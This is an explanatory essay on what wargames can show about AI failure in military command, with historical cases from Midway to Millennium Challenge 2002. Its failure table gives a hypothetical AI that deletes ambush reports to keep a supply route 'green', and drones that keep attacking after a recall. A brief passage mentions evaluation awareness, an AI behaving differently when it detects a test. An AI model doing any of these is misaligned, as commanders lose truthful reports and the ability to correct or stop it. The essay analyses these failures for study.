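# What wargaming can and cannot reveal about AI failure in military command

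## Wargames, command systems and the kinds of AI failure

A wargame is a structured contest in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences, without needing to move real forces. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces the modern form to Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer, von Reiswitz, and his son wrote instructions for representing tactical manoeuvres, which the chief of the general staff introduced to the army. Other countries copied the technique, and armed forces still use it to train commanders and find weaknesses in plans.

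Commanders now use AI to sort intelligence, propose targets and draft plans, and wargames have become one way to study how that AI might fail. These games bear on three questions that people often confuse: how people respond to a failing AI, how an AI behaves inside a game, and how likely the failure is in real command. A game can give good evidence on one of these questions and none on the other two.

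### How a wargame runs

Most military games have two main sides, Blue (the sponsor's own) and Red (its opponent). A third group, control, runs the game, feeds in events and decides outcomes. Wargamers often call this group the white cell, although the UK Ministry of Defence reserves "white" for diplomats, aid agencies and similar bodies. In the classic layout, each side sits at its own table and control sits at a third, and control tells players only what it judges they would know.

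Control begins each turn by telling each side the date, the state of its forces and what it knows of the enemy. Blue and Red then confer separately and write orders. Blue might send two frigates through a strait while Red mines it. Control decides what happens when the two sets of orders meet, which gamers call adjudication. It then moves the clock forward by anything from minutes to years, tells each side what that side would find out, and opens the next turn. Losses carry over from one turn to the next. After the last turn, the players go back over their decisions with the analysts. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, treat this debrief as essential, because much of a game's value lies in how and why players made their decisions.

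Rigid adjudication settles each clash with rules, tables or a computer model, while free adjudication leaves it to the judgement of experienced umpires. Most games fall between the two, and umpires may overrule a result from the tables if they find it implausible. Control can also interrupt play with an inject, an event such as a weapon misfire or a dead satellite link, to give the players a problem that might never arise in ordinary play.

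Wargames vary widely in size. Some need a map, a few officers and an afternoon. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) describes one that occupied more than 150 people for two weeks and ended on March 27, 2026.

Exercises and tabletop exercises are often called wargames too. An exercise is practice with real units, staffs or equipment, and may contain a wargame. According to the NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, organisers generally use an exercise to check how well people follow training, plans and procedures, while a wargame leaves them free to try something else. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of a scenario, usually without an active opponent or detailed rules. Organisations apply these labels loosely, so it is safer to look at what the players could do and who opposed them.

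### Teaching, exploring and testing

One set of wargame rules can serve several purposes. Between 1942 and 1945 the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit used games to work out how U-boats were attacking convoys, and correctly concluded that the boats were slipping in among the merchant ships. It also used the same kind of game to teach escort officers.

In a teaching game, the players are meant to learn, and the control team may steer events towards the lesson. An exploratory game starts from a poorly understood problem and may be most useful for raising a question that nobody had thought to ask. A game that tests a hypothesis demands more discipline. Its designers must decide beforehand what will differ between groups of players and what they will measure, and they need enough players or repetitions to distinguish a real difference from chance.

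*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports a game of this last type. In early 2023 the game's designers recruited 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security and split them at random into two groups. Everyone played Green State in a crisis with Purple State, a nuclear rival, over a small ally. The groups' briefings differed only in the intelligence estimate, which described Purple's AI capabilities to one group and left them unknown to the other. In the first round each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The two groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference, though with 29 players only a large difference would probably have shown. The designers had also fixed Purple's moves in advance, which kept the groups comparable but meant that Purple escalated whatever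 Green did, so no player could calm the crisis.

### What sort of knowledge a game yields

*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006), written when Rubel chaired the wargaming department of the US Naval War College, gives the most careful account of what people can learn from wargames. Rubel considers knowledge valid if it corresponds to the world well enough to help solve problems in it. How much a game can offer depends on how uncertain the problem is, which he grades on a scale borrowed from the analyst John Hanley. The scale runs from engineering problems, in which everything is known, to problems with a known spread of starting conditions, such as a submarine's position within a patch of ocean, then to problems in which chance governs the outcome of an action, and then to problems that depend on an opponent's free choice. War belongs at the far end, where people do not know enough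 even to say which of these kinds of problem they face.

Wargames are loosely structured tools suited to loosely structured problems, and the knowledge they produce is also imprecise. Rubel calls this knowledge "indicative" because it can indicate what might happen in a situation and which causes might lead to which effects, but someone must then apply judgement to it. It cannot predict what will happen, because bad luck can defeat even a sound decision in a real war and the game leaves out an unknown number of things that matter.

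Some findings are firmer. In one homeland security game, officials of a state emergency agency learned that they had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive. This finding did not depend on the scenario, because the rule existed outside the game.

Rubel makes a larger exception for command and control. When staffs in separate rooms pass reports and orders over real networks, they are really exercising command, even though the ships are imaginary. Analysts can therefore treat their observations of command and control like experimental data, although most games run only once. They must keep these observations separate from the simulation's results. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, Blue's networked commanders decided fast, struck first and won overwhelmingly, and the official assessment praised speed of command. Rubel, who watched the game, thought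 this conclusion worthless because a small cell playing the national leadership, under pressure from the game's directors, had approved everything unrealistically fast.

The method of adjudication matters for the same reason. If good rules determined events throughout a game, an analyst can look for the causes of its outcome, as a historian would with a battle. Umpires in a freely adjudicated game may have started from the situation the sponsor needed next and invented the losses that led to it. Such a game can expose a flaw in a plan but cannot show who would win. Counting how often something happened across several games does not help either. Rubel imagines two games in which a certain type of ship keeps sinking. One studied the ship's defences, while in the other the umpires sank it to see how headquarters handled the reports.

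### What AI does in command today

An AI-enabled command system is software that uses AI to combine information, propose plans or targets, or direct weapons for a commander. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024. Vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and draw a yellow box around each. A user picks one, the software ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time, distance and fuel, and the user orders the strike. Analysts can also question the data and ask for courses of action through a language model, which is an AI, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, that is trained on text and answers and acts through language. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart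 System* (2026) cites a Pentagon official's count of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September.

On June 25, 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for planning that work under human supervision, MeriTalk reported. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander within seconds. The Pentagon says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

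Some defensive weapons do fire by themselves. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which protects ships against fast incoming threats, detects them by radar and shoots without human approval, according to Defense One (2025). The crew decides earlier, when it puts the gun into automatic mode. Phalanx is old technology and has little in common with a language model, but both raise the question of what a machine has the authority to do between one human decision and the next.

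### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | What goes wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Technical error | A fault in data, sensors or software produces a wrong output | A vision model labels a milk lorry as a missile launcher |
| Automation bias | People accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or their own judgement | An analyst approves the lorry as a target although a second camera shows the milk |
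| Runaway interaction | Two automated sides react to each other too fast for people to step in | Blue's and Red's air defences each answer the other's radar with missiles before either commander hears of it |
| Misalignment | An AI pursues aims or uses means that its principals, the people it acts for, did not intend and would reject | An AI with orders to keep a supply route "green" deletes the reports of ambushes on it |
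| Loss of control | People cannot direct, correct or stop an AI system in time to matter | A commander recalls a drone swarm, jamming blocks the order, and the attack goes on |

One incident can involve several of these kinds of failure. The mislabelled lorry does no harm until somebody trusts the label, and people trust it more easily under time pressure. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to CSIS, Maven supported more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people worked in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a single target. CSIS also holds that the system can speed up decisions without any loss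 of rigour, but its evidence concerns productivity and includes no error rate. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000.

Runaway interaction between two machines can start what some writers call a "flash war", even when each machine does exactly what its makers intended. In *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS considers this unlikely, though not impossible, between nuclear powers, because wars are rare in the data from which algorithms learn and a human will almost certainly be in the loop. The second reason is weaker for a ship's gun, where humans are already less involved.

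A rough way to tell misalignment from technical error is to ask whether better information would fix the failure. If the vision system gets a clearer picture of the lorry, its label should change. The AI that deletes ambush reports already has the right information, and the problem is its goal. Often the cause is an order that states only part of what the commander wants. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, about an experimental planning tool named COA-GPT, describes communicating intent clearly to machines as a major scientific hurdle.

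Misalignment and loss of control can also occur separately. If a staff spots the deleted reports and shuts the software down, the AI was misaligned but still under control. The jammed drones are out of control, even though they are pursuing exactly the aim their commander gave them.

An AI that obeys a harmful order is not misaligned in this sense. If a commander orders a strike on a hospital and the system plans it, the system has done what its principal intended. The order itself is wrong, and the remedies are law, discipline, and perhaps software that refuses unlawful orders. Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, to cover good conduct as well as fidelity to the principal, but wargames need to distinguish the two. If designers tell a language model to win by any means and it escalates, they learn something about its obedience and restraint, but not whether it would depart from its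 instructions. Cases with more than one principal are hard. If a captain orders something the general has forbidden, an AI that complies follows the captain's intent but not the general's, so someone must decide beforehand whose intent counts.

### Three ways to put an AI into a game

The easiest way to include an AI failure in a wargame is to write it into the script as an inject, which can be called a scripted failure. For example, control announces that Blue's software has put a hospital on the strike list, and the players respond. Every group can receive the same event at the same moment, so their responses can be compared. The game can show whether officers notice the fault, whom they call and whether they switch the system off. It cannot show that an AI would fail in this way, because the designers decided that the failure would happen. In *Algorithmic Stability*, the AI was only a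 passage in the players' intelligence estimate, and no AI made or advised on any decision. The game tested whether beliefs about a rival's AI change the choices of experienced people, though CSIS took the lack of difference between the game's two groups as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

A person can also play the AI. Someone from control, or a specialist, receives the players' instructions and answers as the AI might, following a brief on its aims and abilities. The failure can then be emergent, arising from play and not from the script. For example, the person playing the AI may find a loophole in Blue's orders that the designers had missed. The method is good at finding weaknesses in a chain of command, such as a permission that nobody checks, and at showing how officers cope with a system that adapts to them. However, the behaviour is still one person's idea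 of an AI, and a person will not reproduce the odd mistakes of an image classifier.

Using a real AI in the game removes that guesswork. Rubel's point about command and control applies here too, because the advice a working model gives a staff during a game is real advice. Analysts can record it, change one condition and run it again. Their findings concern that version of the model under those instructions. If models fill every seat, NATO Allied Command Transformation would not call the event a wargame, because its definition requires human decisions. Panda and Reddie likewise object that such games supply data on language models and little on how people would conduct a nuclear crisis. The data on models is still a reason for anyone studying them to run such games. A separate difficulty is evaluation awareness, in which an AI identifies its situation as a test, rightly or wrongly, and may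 then behave differently than it would in service.

None of the three methods can show how far a finding holds outside the game (its external validity) or how often a failure would occur. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a wargame can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable. If three teams in ten lose control of an AI during a game, the 30 per cent describes those teams in that scenario, which the designers probably chose because it was hard. To estimate how often this would happen in a real headquarters, an analyst needs records from real headquarters: hours of use, recommendations made, and faults found and missed.

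## Midway and Vietnam: how well earlier wargames foresaw real failures

Most wargames about AI in command are too recent to compare with later wars. Older games allow that comparison, and people who argue that wargames can foresee disaster often cite one of three sets: the Japanese navy's games before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the US Naval War College's games between the world wars, and the Pentagon's SIGMA games on Vietnam in the 1960s. In all three cases, later interpretations differ from what happened in the games.

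### Midway

In the spring of 1942 Admiral Yamamoto, commander of Japan's Combined Fleet, planned to seize Midway, an atoll north-west of Hawaii, and to destroy the American aircraft carriers when they came to defend it. His planners assumed that the carriers would still be at Pearl Harbor when the attack began and would take three days to arrive. From May 1 to 4 his commanders wargamed the operation aboard the battleship Yamato, with his chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki, as chief umpire. The invasion succeeded in the game, but when the real battle was fought on June 4, the American carriers were already near Midway, and their aircraft destroyed four Japanese carriers.

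*Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson, 2016) describes two separate umpire rulings in the Midway wargame, which the familiar story combines. In that story, the game predicted what happened at Midway and the umpires hid it. The US Naval History and Heritage Command repeats it in *H-006-1*, an overview of the battle. In its version, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did, the umpire called the move "impossible", and the lost Japanese ships returned to the game.

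The carrier ruling came after Red's carriers appeared earlier than the plan allowed for and heavily damaged the Japanese carriers in a flank attack. An umpire declared this impossible, moved Red's carriers elsewhere and replayed the turn, despite the Red player's tearful pleas. The bomber ruling came after an umpire rolled dice for an attack by aircraft from Midway itself and got nine hits, enough to sink the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which sank only Kaga, and Kaga was afloat again when the players began the next campaign.

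Ugaki had good reason to reduce the bombers' hits. In the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), the museum's curator points out that American B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the Japanese carriers from high altitude and hit nothing. Dive bombers sank the carriers. Ugaki's three hits were therefore closer to what happened than the nine given by the dice, and correcting an implausible result is part of an umpire's job.

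The carrier ruling is much harder to defend. The Red player had found that the plan had no answer to an attack by enemy carriers while Japan's own aircraft were away bombing the island. Still, the game resembled the real battle partly by luck. Nimitz had his carriers in place because American codebreakers were reading Japanese signals, whereas the Red player just tried a surprise attack. The game showed that an ambush would be very damaging, but gave no reason to think one was coming.

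The evidence for all this is thin. No records of the game survive, and the museum traces the bomber story to a single witness, Mitsuo Fuchida, who led Akagi's air group. His account of the battle contains known errors, such as his claim that Japanese aircraft were minutes from taking off when the American dive bombers arrived. According to official records, they were in their hangars. Hanson is less sceptical because Fuchida's co-author, Okumiya, was the umpire whose ruling Ugaki changed, though Okumiya was hardly an impartial witness. Hanson also cites a separate account of the carrier ruling by another Japanese writer, Chihaya. Ugaki's diary adds some support. After the defeat he wrote that the fleet had "lacked studies" of what to do if enemy aircraft appeared on its flank during an attack, and that this had worried him greatly. The entry does not confirm the umpire's ruling, but it does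 confirm that the fleet still had not solved this problem by June.

Yamamoto had noticed it too. At the end of the game he asked what the carriers would do if the American fleet ambushed them while their aircraft were away. The carrier force's air officer answered with a slogan that roughly means "we'll wipe them out". Dissatisfied, Yamamoto ordered the force's commander, Nagumo, to hold back half of his level bombers, armed with torpedoes, in case of such an ambush. He gave the order only verbally, and the carrier force didn't follow it on the day. According to Hanson, some historians think this may have contributed more than anything else to the defeat. Yamamoto took the warning seriously, but his staff never turned it into a plan. If those historians are right, the usual moral that the Japanese ignored their wargame is too simple.

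The same navy had used a game far better eight months earlier. In September 1941 its officers played the planned attack on Pearl Harbor against a Red side under Captain Ogawa, an intelligence officer who had served as naval attaché in Washington. Red's patrols found the attackers, and its forces disrupted both waves of aircraft and sank two Japanese carriers. The staff changed the route so the carriers would approach from the north and make a fast run south by night, and in the next game the attack succeeded. Another game revealed a shortage of tankers, so planners found more and increased the force to six carriers. But they did not plan what the fleet should do if the American carriers were out of port, as they turned out to be.

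### The Naval War College between the wars

The best-known endorsement of wargaming came from Nimitz, the American commander at Midway. In 1950 he told the US Naval War College that so many people there had played out the war with Japan, in so many ways, that nothing in it had come as a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the Kamikaze tactics", in which pilots deliberately crashed aircraft into ships. Advocates still quote the remark, and it appears in the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook.

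*Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming* (Caffrey, 2000) dates the college's yearly wargames from 1889. Between the world wars, students gamed fleet battles as a regular part of their course, and many of these games were between the United States and Japan. By the mid-1930s, the games had helped turn American planners away from a direct dash across the Pacific and towards a slower advance through captured island bases, which is roughly how the war went.

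The game historian John Curry replayed many of the naval rule sets of the period and compared the college's 1936 rules with the fighting of 1941 to 1945. Curry (2020), in *Professional wargaming*, found that the rules represented much of what the fleet later met but got several things wrong. The most serious omission was a Japanese torpedo, later known as the Long Lance, that could travel about 20,000 metres, as far as a cruiser could usefully fire its guns. American officers did not realise this until 1943, and they attributed torpedo hits on their cruisers to submarines. Curry does not blame the designers for the omission, because American intelligence had not discovered the weapon.

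Curry also warns against judging the games by their rules alone, since the reports and analyses matter as much. The historian John Lillard, whose work Curry draws on, found that the scenarios often differed from the war that followed. Some differences were deliberate, because instructors wanted students to cope with unlikely situations, but others reflected mistaken ideas about future war.

Nimitz's remark is weak evidence that wargames can predict events. Murphy (2017), who is generally friendly to wargaming, detects "a degree of hyperbole" in it in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, and the Long Lance torpedo is a direct counterexample. Nimitz was also addressing the college he was praising, five years after winning the war. Even if the remark were accurate, it would show only that the games were varied. If students play a war in many different ways, something in those games will resemble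 almost anything that happens later, but nobody could have known beforehand which games to believe.

The remark is better evidence that the games educated officers than that they predicted the war. Officers who had spent months working through the distances, fuel and losses of a Pacific war had already thought about many of its problems when they met them, even if the games had got the course of the war wrong. The naval historian Norman Friedman goes further. He thinks the games, in which students in effect acted as researchers, probably made a vital difference to the navy's tactics and strategy.

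### SIGMA and the bombing of North Vietnam

The SIGMA games came closer to a clear warning, and their records survive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's gaming agency ran them from 1962 to 1967, and players made both political and military decisions. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, report that Blue, playing the United States, repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, even as the scenarios, rules and players changed. After the 1962 game, the Red players explained that they had meant to win "even though it might take years", while Blue seemed to want only not to lose.

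The April 1964 game, SIGMA I-64, shows how such a result came about. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* records three teams of about 15 people, two moves over four days, and free adjudication. The players were mostly officers from lieutenant colonel to brigadier general, with civilians of similar standing, including the CIA's Harold Ford. In *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, Ford recalls that some members of Blue firmly believed air power would bring victory. Blue stepped up the bombing, and North Vietnam took heavy punishment but kept increasing its pressure on the South. By the end, Blue could either widen the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility. Senior officials repeated the game in September, with a similarly depressing outcome.

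On the last day of the April game General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, angrily claimed that someone had rigged it. He had an obvious interest in defending bombing, but his complaint does reflect a real limit of free adjudication. The control team used its own judgement, rather than a rule or model, to decide that North Vietnam would hold out. This judgement carries more weight because others had reached it without a game. A month earlier a group of intelligence officers under Robert Johnson of the State Department had studied the same question and concluded that Hanoi cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about saving its factories, and would answer bombing with escalation. The two findings were not fully independent, since intelligence officers also took part in the game.

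Later admirers claim much more. An account by the Hoover Institution (2024), which holds many of the documents, credits the games with correctly predicting the dates on which the United States would begin bombing and land marines at Da Nang, the need for as many as 500,000 troops, and massive discontent at home. The dates are the least impressive of these predictions, because Control sets a game's calendar and anyone who knew the government's plans could have come close. The government was already drawing up the bombing campaign, and according to Ford, officials at the White House agreed in early September 1964 that air attacks were inevitable and would probably begin early in the new year.

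The claim about public discontent also needs qualifying. Ford and a CIA colleague complained in a memo to the agency's director, John McCone, that the April game had "seriously underestimated" American public and congressional opinion. The Pentagon's official report on the game, which Schneider and Ganz quote, did warn that the strategy would need strong public backing, and in 1966 the control team again thought Blue was giving public opinion too little weight. The warning therefore came from people assessing the games, and the players tended to neglect it.

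Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results reached President Lyndon Johnson, rather than stopping with Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. McNamara thought the games put too much weight on human emotion and too little on rational calculation of damage. LeMay and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, also attacked them as useless and biased. The main exception was George Ball, a senior State Department official, who asked his chief, Dean Rusk, why the United States was contemplating air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. In *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, Ford could find no reply to Ball's question.

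The games' effect on McCone is less clear. Schneider and Ganz write that the games lowered his confidence in bombing and escalation. But according to Ford's history, he agreed in May 1964, weeks after the April game, that South Vietnam might be lost unless the United States took action against the North. He wanted to strike hard, and later criticised the actual campaign as too modest to work. Some readers took the game's result as a reason not to bomb at all, but it could also seem a reason to bomb harder, because control had judged only how North Vietnam would respond to the strikes Blue ordered.

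Even a president who believed the games' results might have gone to war. The historian Mark Moyar argued at a Hoover event that Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought defeat would be worse, because one Asian country after another would then fall to communism. The CIA's Board of National Estimates doubted this "domino" theory, but the White House asked for its view only in June 1964, about ten weeks after making the theory official policy. Ford adds that South Vietnam was failing fast, that Washington had little influence over its government, and that Johnson faced an election. The games dealt mainly with whether bombing would work, but Johnson also had to decide what to do if it would not, and all his options looked bad.

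### Why nobody can compute a hit rate

Nobody knows what share of wargame predictions have proved correct, because nobody knows how many were made. Suppose historians agree on 12 striking successes. If these came from 15 predictions, the share is 80 per cent, but if they came from 1,500 it is under 1 per cent.

Curry's project found that most Cold War games about whole campaigns are still classified, lost or otherwise unavailable. The games historians can study are not a representative sample either. Hanson chose Midway partly because it had good sources and partly because a real battle followed the game. Those are sensible reasons for choosing a case study, but they favour games connected to famous events, and few people write about a staff that predicted a disaster that never happened.

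Deciding what counts as a prediction is just as hard. The official result of the Midway game was a Japanese victory, so by that measure the game was wrong. It is known as a prophecy because of a move that the umpires disallowed. The same game also produced the nine bomb hits, which were far too many. People who can choose after the battle which moment to count can find a correct prediction in almost any game.

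Vague findings make it easier to credit a wargame with foresight after the fact. One lesson of the 1962 SIGMA game was that if American troops entered such a conflict "they will be there for some time". This fits Vietnam, but it also fits South Korea, where American troops stayed for decades and the government they defended survived.

Later events can change how accurate a wargame's precise finding looks. Curry discusses a 2003 commercial board game in which Russia sends about 150,000 troops into Ukraine and NATO immediately sends as many to oppose them. In 2020, when he could compare it only with the smaller war of 2014, he called its assumptions about scale completely wrong. Two years later Russia invaded with at least that many troops, although NATO still sent none.

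When planners heed a game's warning, they create the opposite problem, because they remove the evidence that would have confirmed it. In the September 1941 game the Japanese lost two carriers on the way to Pearl Harbor, while in the real attack they lost none. Someone comparing only the losses would count the game as wrong, but the staff had changed the route because of it. Nobody tried the old route, so we can't know whether the Japanese would have lost carriers on it.

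A correct prediction is also weak evidence of a game's value if people could have made it without the game. Robert Johnson's group had already concluded that bombing would fail, so the April 1964 game deserves only part of the credit for that forecast. For these reasons, nobody can apply a success rate from past wargames to a new one, such as a game in which a staff loses control of its AI.

### Useful games with serious errors

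Curry's work is a useful corrective to the success stories because he looked for mistakes. He compared tactical games from 1976 to 1984 that gave odds for what appeared to be the same event. In one example of tank combat, the probabilities ranged from 6 to 96 per cent, and for a guided anti-tank missile they ranged from 26 to 83 per cent. The figures cannot all have been right, but Curry did not compare them with combat records, so he cannot say which game was closest.

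Curry also argues that, until the mid-1970s, a Soviet invasion of western Europe would have run out of supplies in about three days because the Soviet divisions had too few trucks. He noticed the shortage while playing a hobby wargame that made players track supplies, and he found no sign of it in the professional games he could examine. His conclusion rests on his own arithmetic and on the few games available, so it is less secure than the comparison of odds.

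Curry still considers professional wargames invaluable because they help people practise decisions, understand an opponent and see how the parts of a complex problem fit together, even when they misjudge how a war will go. Kristan Wheaton of the US Army War College similarly says in War Room's *Wargaming for Catastrophe* (2020) that games are good at teaching people a mental model of a problem. Schneider, whose own article calls the SIGMA games prophetic, told the Hoover audience that accurate prediction is the wrong test of a good game.

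This defence is reasonable, but if supporters count accurate games as predictions and excuse inaccurate ones as sources of insight, no result can count against wargaming. An insight can also be false. Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues suggest in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that looks valid and leads to poor decisions. A Japanese officer who left the Yamato believing that the plan had passed its test had learned a false lesson from the game.

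The safest insights from a wargame are those people can check outside the game without waiting for a war. Yamamoto's staff could have confirmed in May that the plan contained no response to an ambush. Ugaki could have looked for trials of level bombing against moving ships before deciding how many hits to allow. Similarly, if players discover that an AI planning tool can send orders without a commander's approval, someone can check the real system's permissions the next day.

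## Millennium Challenge 2002: a networked command concept meets a free opponent

Two years after the Global War Game of 2000, in which Blue's networked commanders won by deciding fast, the US military tested the same idea on a much larger scale in Millennium Challenge 2002. Congress had ordered the exercise, which ran from July 24 to August 15 under Joint Forces Command, the headquarters then responsible for developing new ways for the services to fight together. According to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), it cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members at nine live-force sites and 17 simulation sites.

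The scenario was set in 2007. Blue, a team of 350 under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, faced a rogue commander who held much of a country on the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played that commander and led a Red team of 90. Blue's command system contained no AI, but its designers, much like those of today's AI-enabled systems, hoped that a headquarters with enough well-organised information would understand its enemy and act first.

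### The concepts on trial

The main concept was "rapid decisive operations", in which a networked force would finish in weeks a war that might otherwise take months. It depended on "effects-based operations", where planners would choose the effect they wanted on the enemy's behaviour, then pick whatever military, diplomatic, economic or informational means would produce it. For example, Blue attacked the power supply to the rogue commander's oil production to cut his income, and left the rest of the infrastructure alone.

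Planners can only work this way if they know how the enemy will react, and Operational Net Assessment was supposed to give them that knowledge. Analysts combined material from about seven separate intelligence systems and arranged it as causes and effects, so that planners could see the probable effects of each action. They did this largely by hand because suitable software did not exist. A shared network let commanders and staffs at every level see the same material and discuss it.

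Myers (2002), in *Millennium Challenge 2002*, sets out the hypothesis that a headquarters with these tools should be able to carry out rapid decisive operations against a determined enemy of 2007, because it would make better decisions than that enemy. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, had once imagined something even simpler, a "smart box" that would take in his problem on one side and deliver courses of action on the other, according to the Pentagon transcript *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002).

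Van Riper had reason to distrust the test. In a game the year before, Unified Vision 2001, control told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles. Blue had never found them, but control assumed that future sensors would. Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the game supported effects-based operations. Zenko writes that when Van Riper objected, the organisers promised him free play next time. Just before Millennium Challenge, the command's head, General Buck Kernan, said publicly that Red had "the ability to win here".

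### Red's opening attack

Van Riper explained his plan in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a secret report dated August 12, 2002. The Pentagon partly declassified it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

Under its concept, Blue would decide when the fighting started, but it had sent Red a list of demands with a deadline of July 27. Van Riper tried twice to open talks and failed. Because the United States had recently announced a policy of pre-emption, he thought Blue would probably attack at the deadline, so he decided to strike before it.

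Van Riper then had to coordinate a large attack without Blue hearing about it. Blue expected to intercept radio, mobile phones and satellite calls, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had airfield towers signal to aircraft with lights. He also relied on officers who had worked together for years and needed few instructions. Norman Friedman's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2002) reported leaked details that the couriers rode motorcycles and that the signal to attack was a code word in the call to prayer on government radio. These methods contradicted the assumption that a modern enemy must give off signals to coordinate its forces. Control's intelligence staff shared this assumption, believing that once Blue had destroyed certain parts of Red's network, Red would switch to phones that Blue could tap.

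Red prepared its attack where Blue could see it. Friedman describes naval movements, presumably by small boats, that got American crews used to seeing Red's vessels nearby. On July 26, about two-thirds of the aircraft intended for the strike flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue did not react. These preparations exploited the assumption that a headquarters will understand the information it collects. An assessment dated July 15 had already noted that Red's flights over water looked like training to hit a valuable American ship with missiles from several directions almost simultaneously.

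Early on July 27 a second group of amphibious ships came through the strait into the Gulf, and Van Riper attacked. Red fired missiles from land, from merchant ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. The ships' Aegis system, which tracks incoming missiles and tries to shoot them down, could not handle so many at once. Van Riper told Zenko the attack was over in "five, maybe ten minutes".

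The attack surprised Blue's staff more than its commander, Bell, who had sensed what was coming, although his suspicion did not save the fleet. Cash, who could see both sides, said that Operational Net Assessment had "obviously" failed and that control knew it was failing before Red struck. He thought Bell had sensed the attack because commanders talked to each other almost constantly over the shared network and could tell from experience that the staff's advice was wrong. If so, the episode counted against Operational Net Assessment but in favour of the shared network, which was also on trial, although Cash admitted that a commander's gut feeling was hard for an experimenter to measure.

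The game's firmest finding about command is that a real staff using real tools missed a warning. The tools may not have been the only cause. The headquarters that had prepared for 18 months left for Afghanistan in June, and its replacement had less than two weeks' notice. Cash also said the organisers had made the staff use the new tools without changing its old planning methods.

### How control took over the game

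The first dispute was about the fleet's losses. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare reviewed the missile hits ship by ship and judged that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships, among others. Zenko and Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, both give a total of 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, though Zenko counts five amphibious ships. Control's official count was four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Control listed several ships as fully operational that the officer considered destroyed or out of action. Van Riper reports that control had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue, and that it treated air and land losses the same way.

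Control also barred Red from beginning any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because Blue lacked enough people to run the simulation around the clock. Control rewrote the timing rules twice in the first week. Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night. According to the July 29 message that Van Riper reproduces, however, Red would not initiate combat on land "but Blue may".

On the same day, control began to bypass Van Riper. Live troops were waiting to carry out Blue's landings and parachute drop, but Blue had not yet weakened Red enough for them to go ahead, so the exercise director sent orders straight to the man playing Red's chief of staff. One message covered Red's air defences battery by battery. Red was to keep their radars on and absorb Blue's strikes, and control would switch off any batteries still in the way. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary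 Test*, the general commanding Blue's air forces reported that stealth aircraft had managed to "kick down the door" of these defences. That success is weak evidence of how the aircraft would do against crews trying to survive.

Van Riper told his team to follow the new orders, gave up command six days into the game and stayed on as an adviser. On August 5 the game's controllers had Red script the surrender of two of the four disputed islands, because Blue could not gather enough troops to attack all four.

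Two other interventions directly affected the test of Blue's command system. Blue wanted to kill Red's commander, so Red began entering his location in the simulation on August 1, but Blue's surveillance could not find him. From August 5, Red's position reports followed a daily script, and on August 9 a special forces raid killed the commander as scheduled.

In the other case, Bell told a review on August 1 that a planned operation against a terrorist group showed that Operational Net Assessment worked. Van Riper says that special operations staff inside control had given Blue the information, and that the organisers connected it to the database afterwards. At the September briefing, Cash praised what appears to be the same operation as a case in which the assessment had changed a commander's mind.

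Van Riper is not a neutral witness. Zenko notes that Van Riper already distrusted these concepts and set out to expose their weaknesses. He also saw only Red's side of the game. He complained that Blue had made almost no use of propaganda, but control staff later told him that Blue had produced plenty and nobody had passed it on. His evidence is strongest on control's orders, because he copied many of them into his report.

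### The organisers' reply

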